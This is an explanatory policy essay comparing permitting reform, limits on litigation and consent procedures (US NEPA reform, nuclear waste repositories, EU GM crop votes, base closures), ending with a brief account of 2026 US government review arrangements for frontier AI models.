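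Democrats and the renewable energy industry responded by demanding "permit certainty", meaning limits on the government's power to withhold or revoke permits for political reasons. The SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, originally restricted such reversals. A late amendment left offshore wind out of that protection so the administration could keep cancelling those projects, according to ENR's *House Passes NEPA Review Overhaul* (2025). In February 2026 a group of House Democrats finished a bill, SEEC's *Energy Bills Relief Act* (2026), that would forbid special sign-offs for wind and solar unless oil, gas and coal projects faced them too.

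The bill that succeeded, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, protects permits that the government has already issued (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026). President Trump signed it on December 3, 2026. The Senate's version barred federal agencies from rescinding or altering permits in many cases. It covered fossil fuels as well as wind and solar because Democratic presidents had also stopped pipelines and mines, according to Heatmap's *What a President Can and Can’t Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026).

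A protected permit keeps an approval in place, but it can also make a mistake harder to correct. Lawyers who read the text senators released in September found that it would have exempted fully permitted projects from future regulations. Heatmap's *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026) calls this clearly an oversight. Some lawyers also worried that a company might deliberately delay its own permit and then win a large payment in court.

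## How far can lawsuits be limited?

Even if a single authority approves a project on time, a judge may cancel the approval years later. Legislatures can reduce this risk without abolishing lawsuits. Suppose a federal agency approves a power line, and a landowner thinks its environmental study overlooked the effect on local wells. The law could:

- limit who may sue, for instance to people who raised the same point when the agency asked for public comments
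- shorten the limitation period, the time within which the landowner must file
- narrow the grounds, so that the agency has to study fewer kinds of effect
- tell judges to defer to the agency on how thorough a study needs to be
- give the court a date by which to rule, or remove a round of appeals
- restrict the remedy, so that the court can send the study back but can't cancel the approval

Developers usually care most about the remedy a court orders. Vacatur, a court order cancelling the approval, stops the project until the agency decides again. Under a "remand without vacatur", the agency has to correct its study but the approval stays in force, so construction can continue. A developer who faces only this kind of remand has much less reason to worry about who sues or when.

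### How much delay do lawsuits cause?

Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University studied 355 large energy and transport projects that completed environmental impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28% of them, and 89% of those cases included a claim under NEPA. They sued over 64% of the solar projects and 38% of the wind projects. But in 2025 Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, found lawsuits over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Figures for a single technology are probably based on few projects, so the overall rate is a safer guide.

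The institute also found that projects took 53 months to start operating if someone sued and 38 months if nobody did. Lawsuits probably cause only part of that 15-month gap, because opponents tend to sue over large and controversial projects, which would take longer anyway.

A much larger estimate comes from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster building. It reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of the cases overall and 71% of those about energy projects. The energy projects remained in legal doubt for an average of 3.9 years, counted from the publication of the environmental study to the end of the appeal. Joule Post reports this figure as the delay caused by litigation, but the actual delay may be much shorter, because developers can often build during that time if no judge stops them and their lenders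 are willing. The sample also leaves out cases that ended in a lower court, which are usually shorter.

Some restrictions on lawsuits would reduce delay more than others. Suppose opponents sue over 30% of projects, a case takes three years, the agency loses 20% of cases, and each loss adds two years for a new study. If developers won't build until a case is over, the average delay across all projects is about 12 months. Halving the length of cases would cut it to about seven. If courts couldn't cancel approvals and developers built during the case, lawsuits would cause no delay.

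Shortening the limitation period would speed up these cases only by making opponents file earlier. It would mainly benefit the other 70% of developers, who would learn sooner that they won't be sued.

### The lawsuits nobody files

Defenders of NEPA say the problem is small. In a 2020 review of 1,499 federal court decisions, John Ruple and Kayla Race found that opponents sue over about one in 450 NEPA decisions. That rate is compatible with Bennon and Wilson's 28% because most NEPA decisions concern routine matters that need no impact statement.

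Reformers reply that the fear of lawsuits delays projects more than the lawsuits do, because agencies write every major study to survive a hostile judge, and the documents run to hundreds of pages as a result. In the example above, suppose agencies spend an extra six months on every study and cut their chance of losing in court from 20% to 10%. The lower risk of losing saves only about three weeks per project on average. Officials might still choose the longer study, because a defeat in court embarrasses them, while the burden of the extra work falls on the applicant.

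Nobody has measured how much of a typical study is written to satisfy judges. But some opponents of reform, like its supporters, assume that the threat of lawsuits makes officials do more work. Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer, predicts that agencies will put "absolutely minimal effort" into their reviews once courts can no longer cancel a permit over a bad one. If so, the threat must be adding a lot of work now. The two sides disagree about whether that work is worthwhile. Some of it surely is, since a study that could survive a lawsuit is also more likely to have looked at the wells.

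### An oil railway in Utah

The Supreme Court made NEPA cases harder to win before Congress did. In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its environmental impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages. A federal appeals court cancelled the approval in 2023, partly because the board had not fully examined the extra drilling in the basin and refining elsewhere that the railway would encourage.

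In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion held that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects such as oil wells and refineries, and that judges must give agencies "substantial deference" on which effects to study and in how much detail. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to refuse a railway because of what people would do with the oil.

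Kavanaugh added that a court need not cancel an approval over a faulty study unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better study. This would be a sensible limit even for people who value NEPA, because it prevents a court from stopping a project over an omission that made no difference but lets it act when the omission could have changed the agency's decision.

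### The permitting law of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act goes further. Republican Senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic Senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced it on September 30, 2026. The Senate put the text into an unrelated tax bill and passed that bill 62 to 33 on November 19. The House agreed 249 to 176 on December 1, according to LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025), a running record of the bill. President Trump signed it two days later.

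Many of its limits on lawsuits resemble those in the House's SPEED Act. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026) describes the bill and the earlier rules.

| | Earlier rule | SPEED Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Up to six years | 150 days | 150 days |
| Usual remedy for a faulty review | Court cancels the approval | Remand only | Remand only |
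| Speed of the courts | No general deadline | Courts must rule within set times | Cases go straight to an appeals court |
| Changing or revoking a permit | Allowed if lawful and reasoned | Restricted, with exceptions | Restricted, with exceptions |

The shorter limitation period probably matters less than the new remedy, although it attracted the most attention and Joule Post calls it the law's "sharpest single change". Bookbinder, who opposed almost everything else in the NEPA part of the bill, thought 150 days was enough, because people who have followed a review can decide quickly and normally want to file early. But Joule Post reports that the limit covers every lawsuit filed after December 3. If so, it has a harsh effect, because opponents of a project approved the previous spring apparently lost their right to sue on the day Trump signed the law.

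Only people who commented on the review may now sue, only over an issue they raised themselves, and only if they allege "direct harm". According to Bookbinder, courts previously let a person sue over a point someone else had raised, because the agency had already had a chance to answer it. Now, if one neighbour warned about the wells and another about noise, only the first can sue about the wells. Groups with lawyers can protect themselves by commenting on everything, so the rule will mostly block lawsuits by people without lawyers. It applies only to projects whose comment period comes after the law took effect.

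Judges can no longer halt a project at the start of a case solely because of a possible NEPA violation. If they later find that the review was inadequate, they can only send it back to the agency, and the project may proceed in the meantime. A developer could therefore finish building before the court rules.

Skipping the lower court should save time, though lawyers told Law360 that it won't necessarily produce faster results (*Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push*). Most cases will go to the appeals court for the region where the project is. Democrats on ENR and EPW, the two Senate committees that wrote the bill, say in a summary that under an early November draft, cases about interstate gas pipelines would still go to the appeals court in Washington.

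### New deadlines, and a travel ban

The law gives agencies until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their NEPA procedures. It also ties the timetable for checking effects on endangered species to the NEPA deadlines that Congress set in 2023. States have at most nine months, instead of the usual one year, to decide whether certain gas and electricity transmission projects meet water quality standards, and they need "clear and convincing evidence" to refuse.

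The bill as introduced set deadlines for each step towards a permit and let applicants go to court to enforce them. It also had penalties for officials that Bookbinder calls "somewhat bizarre". If an agency missed a deadline, the senior career staff responsible for the review would have to spend at least half of each week on the overdue work. The agency's head could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until that work was finished.

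The early November draft kept the travel ban and extended it to the head of the Army Corps of Engineers. Unlike the cap on fees for nuclear reviews, the ban doesn't take money from the people doing the work, but it could encourage an agency head to sign an unfinished review before an important trip. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must also fund enough staff if it wants agencies to handle permits well, which fits the evidence from drug review.

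Under these rules, an applicant can sue an agency for being late, but the landowner can't get a court to stop a project over an inadequate study. Under another section of the law, if an agency starts refusing one type of project more often than it did over the previous ten years, a refused applicant may argue in court that the agency is acting in bad faith. The government can reply with a lawful reason for the change, according to the summary by ENR and EPW Democrats. Congress wrote this section with wind and solar developers in mind, but it could also make officials reluctant to refuse a bad project if they have recently refused several like it.

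### Can an illegal permit become permanent?

The most disputed part of the law is Section 1401, on "project certainty". Once a project has all the federal permits it needs, agencies may not change or revoke them in ways that would stop it from being built or running at normal capacity. Exceptions include court orders and harm to human health or the environment.

Seventeen state attorneys general warned the Senate on November 9 that this could force future governments to keep unlawful permits that no court had reviewed. If an administration issued permits without proper checks and nobody sued within 150 days, the next administration would have to leave them in place. The environmental law group Earthjustice shared this concern. In *Yes, the Permitting Bill Really Could Lock in Illegal Permits*, Sankar (2026) predicted a rush of permitting under Trump.

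C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to answer the attorneys general. The firm's memo covers the text that the Senate passed and relies mainly on an exception for action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". The firm concludes that agencies can still adopt general rules, such as stricter pollution limits, and apply them to projects with protected permits. It also thinks courts are unlikely to protect permits that an agency kept secret or had not made final.

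If this reading is right, the law is less dangerous than its critics fear but protects developers less than its supporters hope, because federal agencies nearly always act under some law or regulation. For example, an administration that disliked wind power could write a general rule about tall structures near airfields and apply it to every wind farm. Judges will have to decide whether the exception covers such a rule, and the more narrowly they read the exception, the harder it will be to correct a permit that should never have been issued.

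The same uncertainty affects what happens after a remand. Suppose a court sends back a study that ignored the wells, and the agency then finds that the power line will damage them. Bookbinder thought the original bill would stop the agency from changing the permit in response. The later exception for environmental harm may allow the change. If it doesn't, the corrected study would have no effect on the project.

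### Who wanted the law

The bill divided people who usually agree about climate policy. At least 46 House Democrats voted for it, although their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, urged them not to. According to Heatmap News' *The Big Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill Is Headed to Trump’s Desk* (2026), he said it went too far in gutting environmental laws, undermined tribal sovereignty and would not stop Trump's campaign against renewable energy. Josh Harder, a California Democrat who voted yes, argued that clean energy would win on "a level playing field".

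Business groups were more united. In *U.S. Chamber Celebrates President Trump’s Signing of Permitting Reform into Law* (2026), U.S. Chamber of Commerce president Suzanne Clark blamed "permitting delays and endless lawsuits" for the high cost of infrastructure. The environmental group NRDC (2026) called the bill's changes to the electricity grid critically important but was concerned about its changes to environmental law.

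Treisman (2026) reports in *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill that both sides say will reshape* that tribal groups joined environmental, public health and historic preservation groups in asking the House to improve the bill or kill it. Tribes have particular reason to worry that the new law reduces the number of projects that trigger review under the National Historic Preservation Act, a change that got less attention. That act requires federal agencies to consult tribes about projects that might damage places of religious or cultural importance to them. A tribe that doesn't learn about a project in time to comment will also lose its right to sue under NEPA.

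Whether the law leads to more clean energy will depend partly on who applies it. Whitehouse wanted it to help renewable projects, which Trump has not been keen to support, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026). A limit on lawsuits makes approvals more secure, but it doesn't help a wind farm that the government won't approve.

### Britain screens out weak cases

Britain has cut back lawsuits over infrastructure differently, by rejecting hopeless cases early while still letting judges cancel an unlawful consent. Opponents of a large project have six weeks to challenge its development consent order, less than a third of the new American limit. They also need a judge's permission to proceed.

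Until recently, opponents could ask for permission to bring a legal challenge three times. A judge first considered the written papers. If the judge refused, they could ask again at a hearing, and then at the Court of Appeal. The National Infrastructure Commission reported in 2023 that 58% of consents had been legally challenged in recent years, up from a long-term average of 10%. The government said each case took about a year and a half to resolve.

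The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 removes the initial decision based on written papers, so cases go straight to a hearing. If the judge finds a case "totally without merit", the opponents who brought it can't appeal. Opponents with an arguable case can still take it further.

This system can still stop projects. In February 2021 the High Court cancelled the consent for Norfolk Vanguard, a large offshore wind farm, after a local resident sued. The minister had put off considering how the wind farm's onshore buildings would look alongside those of a neighbouring one, although the information was available. The government reconsidered and approved the project again a year later.

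That case supports both sides of the argument, because the resident was right about the law but the country waited a year for the same decision. Under the American rule, the developer could have kept its consent while the minister reconsidered, but the minister would then have had little reason to take the task seriously. Britain's approach keeps pressure on the minister to do so, and saves time only on cases that opponents were almost certain to lose.

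### A pipeline beyond the reach of the courts

Congress can also approve a project itself and forbid courts to review it. It did this for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries natural gas about 300 miles from West Virginia to Virginia.

FERC approved the pipeline in October 2017. The company still needed permits from several other agencies, and a federal appeals court in Richmond repeatedly cancelled them. In 2018 the court found that the US Forest Service had not properly examined how much soil construction would wash into streams. The Forest Service issued a new approval, and in January 2022 the court cancelled that too, partly because the agency had ignored measurements of sediment from stretches where construction had begun. Sediment was a real problem, and in 2019 the company had agreed to pay Virginia $2.15 million over more than 300 alleged violations, mostly of rules on erosion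 and runoff.

In June 2023 Congress put a section about the pipeline into the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which also set deadlines for NEPA reviews. The section approved all the permits that agencies had already issued and gave the Army Corps of Engineers 21 days to issue the remaining ones. It also barred courts from reviewing the permits. Opponents could still challenge the section, but only in the appeals court in Washington.

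In July, the Richmond court ordered work to stop anyway while it considered whether Congress could do this. The Supreme Court lifted those orders within weeks, and the pipeline opened in June 2024. Its cost had risen from an estimated $3.5 billion to almost $8 billion.

No other limit on lawsuits is as complete, but this one depends on powerful political supporters. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia had pressed for the pipeline since 2022, when his party needed his vote. Congress could not do this for hundreds of projects. It also never decided whether the Forest Service had been right about the streams.

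The 2026 law might not have saved the pipeline either. Its ban on cancelling permits applies to faulty NEPA reviews, but the Richmond court had also found violations of other laws, including those on national forests and endangered species. Arnold & Porter's memo for C2ES Action concludes that the new law mostly does not change the remedies under other permitting statutes, though the memo does not examine endangered species law. Opponents who can no longer stop a project under NEPA will therefore have good reason to sue under another law.

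### Mistakes that only a lawsuit finds

Agencies lost 29% of the energy cases in the Breakthrough Institute's sample. In each case they lost, officials had approved something without doing what the law required, and without a lawsuit they would probably never have had to correct it. The figure doesn't show what share of all energy projects are unlawful, because opponents pick the weakest approvals to challenge and most projects never reach an appeals court.

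How much this matters depends on whether agencies change their decisions after correcting a NEPA study. Bookbinder concedes that they usually don't, and that judges had already become more reluctant to cancel permits for this reason. If nine out of ten corrected studies lead to the same approval, cancelling all ten permits delays nine sound projects to stop one bad one. That can still be worthwhile if the bad project would do enough damage.

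As with default approval, the main danger in letting construction continue is permanent harm. Once a dam has flooded a valley, a corrected study of what used to live there is useless. The 2026 law makes no general exception for permanent harm in NEPA claims. Kavanaugh's approach of asking whether a better study might have changed the decision handles these cases better, if a judge can stop work while considering the question.

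Lawsuits also enforce several of the measures that reformers want. AT&T needed a judge to get its antenna approved in Colonie, and the Hoopa Valley Tribe needed one to enforce the one-year limit on state vetoes. If only applicants could have sued over missed deadlines, nobody would have enforced that limit, because the applicant, the dams' owner, had agreed to ignore it.

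## Can the public's consent be obtained by a fixed procedure?

Nobody can order the public to agree, as a court can order a late official to decide. But a legislature can settle in advance who will vote, on what exact question, by what date, and what happens if they don't vote by then. The best comparison of such procedures comes from nuclear waste, because Finland, Sweden and the United States all asked people to accept nearly the same thing. Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and all three countries planned to seal it in tunnels deep underground.

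### Finland asked the municipality first

In 1983 the Finnish government gave the nuclear power companies until the end of 2000 to find a suitable site. The Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, published in the state's legal database Finlex, then fixed the order of decisions. The council of the host municipality must support the project before the government can make a "decision in principle" that it is good for society as a whole. Parliament votes last and may only reverse the government's decision or leave it in force "as such", so members can't attach conditions or substitute a different plan.

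Posiva, a company owned by the power companies, studied four sites in detail and found them all suitable. It chose Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power plant and seemed willing. Every household there and in the neighbouring municipalities received a report on the project, according to the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001). The talks about what Eurajoki would get in return were less open. A working party of the company and the municipality met 21 times over two years, and researchers could not read its minutes until after a court ruling in 2006.

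Posiva's *Selecting the Site* records that Eurajoki's council, which had a veto, approved the site by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000. The government approved it on December 21, ten days before its own deadline. Parliament ratified the decision on May 18, 2001, by 159 votes to 3, with 37 members absent, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site*.

The decision let Posiva dig research tunnels, but building and operating the repository would each need a further licence. The decision would lapse if Posiva did not apply for the construction licence within 15 years, and the company had no right to compensation if the government refused a licence. Councillors and members of parliament could therefore say yes without claiming to know that the repository would be safe.

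The safety review took longer than planned. Posiva applied for an operating licence in December 2021, and the ministry asked the radiation safety authority, STUK, for an opinion by the end of 2023. The ministry later extended the deadline in stages to June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). STUK published a favourable assessment in August, and the government granted the licence in October. If silence had counted as approval at the original deadline, Posiva would have had its licence more than two years before STUK finished its review.

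Posiva still can't bury any fuel until STUK has inspected the facility. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) forecasts that burial will begin in the first half of 2027, about seven years behind the original schedule. Posiva itself has given no date.

Finland is now changing the procedure. In June 2026 its parliament passed a new Nuclear Energy Act by 126 votes to 61 (Finnish Parliament, *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp*, 2026). Under the government's March bill, ministers would make the decision in principle and parliament would only receive a report (World Nuclear News, *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*). Opponents in the debate argued that parliament represents the whole of society and should keep its vote. They also objected that the decision in principle would no longer require a statement from the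 host municipality, while a supporter told parliament that the bill had strengthened municipalities' role.

The government wants to attract investors for new reactors, and a vote that a company might lose is a risk to them. But removing the vote also has a drawback for investors, because the lopsided 2001 result probably helped the repository survive 25 years of changing governments.

### Swedish municipalities that said no

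Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, began looking in the 1990s for municipalities willing to host a repository for spent fuel. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, voted no in referendums, and SKB went elsewhere. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. It planned to pack the fuel into copper canisters at a plant in Oskarshamn. Östhammar and Oskarshamn already had nuclear power stations.

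Both municipalities also had a veto. Oskarshamn's council voted in favour in June 2018 (World Nuclear News, *Swedish municipality gives approval for fuel repository*). Östhammar's council agreed on October 13, 2020, by 38 votes to 7 with three abstentions (Dalton, 2020, *Municipality Approves Repository Plans, Paving Way For Gov't Go-Ahead*). In the municipality's poll that year, 82% of respondents had supported the plan (*Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*). The government approved both facilities on January 27, 2022. SKB broke ground at Forsmark in January 2025 but does not expect to bury any fuel there until the 2030s.

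Östhammar had to vote before it knew all the terms. The municipality wants the conditions "stated clearly before we make our veto decision", according to a presentation by Sjoberg (2024). But the Government of Sweden's *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022) explains that a court was to set them only after the government had approved the project. *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, by MKG, an environmental group that scrutinises the project, reports that some councillors also asked why they were voting before they had seen the review of an experiment on how the canisters and the surrounding clay would last.

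The Swedish veto was legally weaker than the Finnish one because the government could override a municipality if a waste repository was exceptionally important to the country and no other site was more suitable. The government never did so, and after Storuman and Malå, people had good reason to believe that SKB would accept a refusal.

### Nevada's veto lasted three months

The United States also gave the host a right to refuse, but limited the time for overriding it. Under the *Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982* (U.S. House of Representatives), a state's governor could veto the President's choice of site. Congress then had 90 days of session to override the veto by simple majorities in both houses, and if it did nothing, the veto stood. The act also supplied the wording of the override, with blanks for the site and the date.

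In 1987 Congress told the Energy Department to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. President George W. Bush approved it on February 15, 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed it on April 8. On May 8 the House voted 306 to 117 to override the veto.

Senate majority leader Tom Daschle tried to kill the project by not calling a vote. This would normally have worked, but the act let other senators call one, and a Republican did (*Yucca Mountain Approved by Congress*). The Senate voted 60 to 39 on July 9 (AIP, *Senate Vote Allows Yucca Mountain Project to Proceed*, 2002). Bush signed the resolution on July 23, 106 days after the veto.

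Dario Herrera, who chaired the county commission in Las Vegas, was right when he said, "Today we lost a battle, but we will win the war" (PBS, 2002). The Energy Department planned to apply for a licence for Yucca Mountain in December 2004, according to Physics Today's *Senate Approves Yucca Mountain, but Nevada Continues to Fight* (2002), but it did not apply until June 2008. By then Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate. Barack Obama had promised to stop the project. His administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress soon stopped paying for the work.

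In 2013 a court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to continue its review with the money it had left. The commission's staff found in 2015 that the design met most requirements, but the Energy Department lacked rights to the land and water it needed. Nevada, which had lost its veto, still controlled the water. The commission never issued a licence, and the United States has no permanent site for about 95,000 tonnes of used fuel, according to Joule Post.

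The override was fast because it settled only one of the approvals the project needed. The project still needed a licence, and it needed new money every year, so each budget was another approval that could fail. Nevada cared about Yucca Mountain every year, while few politicians in other states had much to gain from defending it.

Yucca Mountain more likely failed because Nevada had not agreed to the repository than because Congress voted too early. Opponents also objected to the timing of the vote, and the League of Conservation Voters pointed to an official count of 293 unresolved technical issues and to a review board's finding that the technical basis was "weak to moderate". But incomplete evidence can't be the main reason for the failure, because Finland's parliament also voted long before the safety review was finished, for a repository that Eurajoki had agreed to.

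### Why a right to refuse didn't prevent a yes

Vetoes do much less damage when a project has several possible hosts. Suppose four municipalities each have a 30% chance of accepting a repository. The chance of success is less than 1% if all four must agree, but 76% if one is enough. Storuman's refusal delayed SKB somewhat, but the company could look elsewhere. Once Congress had ruled out every site except Yucca Mountain, a refusal by Nevada would have ended the programme, so supporters had to override it.

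A municipality with the power to refuse can bargain, and it can take part in early studies without committing itself. Residents who know they can still say no have less reason to oppose the first test borehole.

The Nordic results partly reflect who was asked. According to Sjoberg, the nuclear power plant and SKB are two of Östhammar's largest private employers, so many voters knew the industry and depended on it. Nevada has no nuclear power plant, but the federal government had tested nuclear weapons there for decades. A Nordic procedure might have failed to win consent in Nevada too, but a refusal would at least have made the Energy Department look elsewhere.

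The size of the area that holds the veto also matters. In 2012 the commissioners of Nye County, where Yucca Mountain is, told the Energy Department that they consented to host the repository, but the state government still opposed it. If the 1982 act had given the veto to counties, as Finland and Sweden gave it to municipalities, Yucca Mountain might now be an example of local consent.

### European governments that wouldn't decide

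The European Union's procedure for genetically modified crops usually ends without agreement among the member states. A company applies through a national authority, and the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it. If they reach no result, they vote again in an appeal committee. If that vote also produces no result, the Commission decides.

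Approving or rejecting a crop requires a qualified majority, which means 55% of the member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If governments representing 60% of the population oppose a crop and the others support it, neither side wins. Abstentions make a result even less likely because they count for neither side. In February 2014, under slightly different voting rules, 19 of the 28 governments opposed letting farmers grow a type of GM maize and only five supported it, but the opponents still fell short of the majority they needed.

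Governments have some reason to like this arrangement. They can tell voters they never approved the crop, while farmers go on buying imported GM feed and the Commission takes the blame. In 2017 the Commission proposed ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee and publishing how each government voted, but the governments did not adopt the idea. A deadlock also leaves the final decision to the body that wrote the draft, much as the tied vote at FERC gave PJM the rule it had proposed.

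In 2015 the EU let member states opt out of growing GM crops. While an application is pending, a government can ask to have its territory left out. If the company doesn't object within 30 days, the exclusion takes effect, so the company's silence counts as consent to a ban. Otherwise the government can pass a ban for reasons such as land use or farm policy, as long as these don't contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. Within months, 17 of the 28 member states had asked to exclude their whole territory.

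When the Commission put GM maize for cultivation to the vote again in 2017, the governments deadlocked as before, even though they could refuse the crop at home. Supporters of that opt-out had hoped it would stop governments from blocking crops for everyone else.

An opt-out is also hard to apply to anything that crosses borders. The Commission proposed a similar right to refuse GM food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected it in October 2015, largely because goods move freely within the EU. It is much easier for a government to ban growing a crop than to keep imported soybeans out of animal feed.

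The latest rules reduce the number of votes instead. They cover new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. Category 1 plants, which conventional breeding could also have produced, are exempt from most GM rules, so governments will no longer vote on each one. Category 2 plants, which have more complex changes, still need authorisation and labels, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). Member states may ban farmers from growing category 2 plants, as ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* reports. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force, which means summer 2028 at the earliest.

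The European Parliament cleared this law on June 17, 2026, under a procedure that favours approval. At that stage, Parliament could reject or amend the text only with a majority of all 720 members, or 361 votes, so the law would have passed even if members had voted 350 to 250 to reject it. It would also have been adopted if Parliament had not decided before the deadline. Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for new genomic techniques regulation* reports that opponents lacked the support to change or reject it.

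### A list that Congress could only reject

The United States used a similar rule to close military bases. By the 1980s the armed forces had more bases than they needed, but every closure would eliminate jobs in some politician's district. A 1977 law required the Pentagon to notify Congress and study the effects before any large closure, and the Pentagon closed no major base for the next decade.

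Congress then created the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. The Pentagon proposes a list of bases to close or reorganise. An independent commission visits bases, holds hearings, and writes its own list, which the President must accept whole or send back. If the President accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the entire list within 45 days. The Pentagon must start the closures within two years and finish them within six.

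Voting on the whole list changes members' incentives. Suppose 30 of the 435 House districts each have a base on the list, and each closure costs its own district $100 million but saves every district $1 million in taxes. Getting a base removed from the list would gain its district $99 million, and colleagues might help that district's member in return for the same favour later. If every such deal succeeded, no base would close. But when members can vote only on the whole list, approving it gains 405 districts $30 million each and costs the other 30 districts $70 million each.

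The default also protects members of Congress. They can let the list take effect without voting for it, and those who lose a base can vote against it and tell their voters they fought. Rejecting the list takes a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Since he has already accepted the list, opponents would probably need two-thirds of both houses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rules do prevent a committee from blocking a vote on the resolution.

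Five rounds took place between 1988 and 2005, and Congress never rejected a list. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting that year's list. Officials estimated that the five rounds saved $12 billion a year, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon Must Follow Lengthy Process to Shutter Bases, Cut Excess Military Infrastructure* (2014). The 2005 round cost about $35 billion to carry out, instead of the $21 billion the commission had expected.

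As with default approval, the plan went ahead if Congress did nothing, but here a commission and the President had already approved the closures. Congress had also agreed to be bound before its members knew which bases would be listed. It refused to be bound again when the Pentagon asked for another round in 2015 (Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report*).

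The closures also lasted because they were finished quickly. Within six years a base had closed, and reopening it would have required new money and a new political majority. At Yucca Mountain, opponents only had to wait for a year in which Congress did not fund the project.

### Whose yes counts?

These procedures differ over whose agreement they require and what they do with silence.

| Decision | What counts as consent | If the last body to be asked does nothing |
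|---|---|---|
| Finnish repository | Votes by the host council and parliament, and a government decision | No repository |
| Swedish repository | Votes by two municipal councils and a government decision | No repository |
| Yucca Mountain | Votes by both houses of Congress, overriding the state | The state's veto stands |
| GM crops in the EU | A qualified majority of governments or, without one, the Commission's approval | No approval |
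| US base closures | No rejection by Congress | The bases close |

The size of a majority is a poor guide to whether a decision will last. Yucca Mountain received 72% of the votes cast in the House, almost the same as the 74% in Eurajoki's council. But Eurajoki's councillors were voting on a repository in their own municipality, while for nearly all House members the repository would be in someone else's state. So a percentage alone would not be enough to define the public "buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

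A local vote has a different weakness, because people who can't vote may also be at risk. Eurajoki's neighbours could comment on the repository but not refuse it. That arrangement is reasonable if the danger stays near the site, but a municipality can't accept a risk on behalf of a whole continent.

Silence is good evidence of consent only if the people who stay silent know what is at stake and can easily object. Members of Congress met these conditions because they had the list of bases, 45 days and a guaranteed chance to vote. If a family never hears about a building planned next door, their silence isn't good evidence that they consent to it.

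Nobody can ask the people who will live above the Olkiluoto repository in a thousand years whether they consent to it. Finland's government partly allowed for this by requiring a design that lets later generations reopen the repository. Posiva had to submit plans for bringing the canisters back to the surface, with an estimate of the cost, before it could get a construction licence.

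## Which devices appear in the AI reviews tried or proposed in 2026?

In 2026 the US government took a larger role in deciding when companies released some frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. It relied on invitations and pressure because Congress had not created a formal review. AI companies and members of Congress proposed more formal arrangements. Five questions help compare them: how long the reviewer has, what happens when that time runs out, who decides, who can go to court, and what part the public plays.

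### Thirty days of access

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026. The White House had postponed a ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns that the draft could make American companies less competitive. The draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final version gives it 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Taft notes that voluntary testing predates the order, since companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already submitted models to the Commerce Department for security tests.

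The order gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to prepare a classified test of how well AI models can hack computers and a voluntary framework for early government access. The test includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, the developer of such a model can let the government use it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

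The 30 days limit how long officials have access to the model. Unlike a shot clock, this limit doesn't require officials to decide anything. The order gives them no power to approve a release, or to stop one if they find a serious problem. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that.

By its own terms, the order also does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a company that releases a model without taking part breaks no rule in the order.

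### Off the market, then a green light

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic. Mythos had alarmed officials since April, when Anthropic announced how good it was at hacking. The latest Fable model had gone on general sale three days before the controls. Export controls normally restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, but these forced both models out of public use. The models later returned, and in November Anthropic released newer versions of both.

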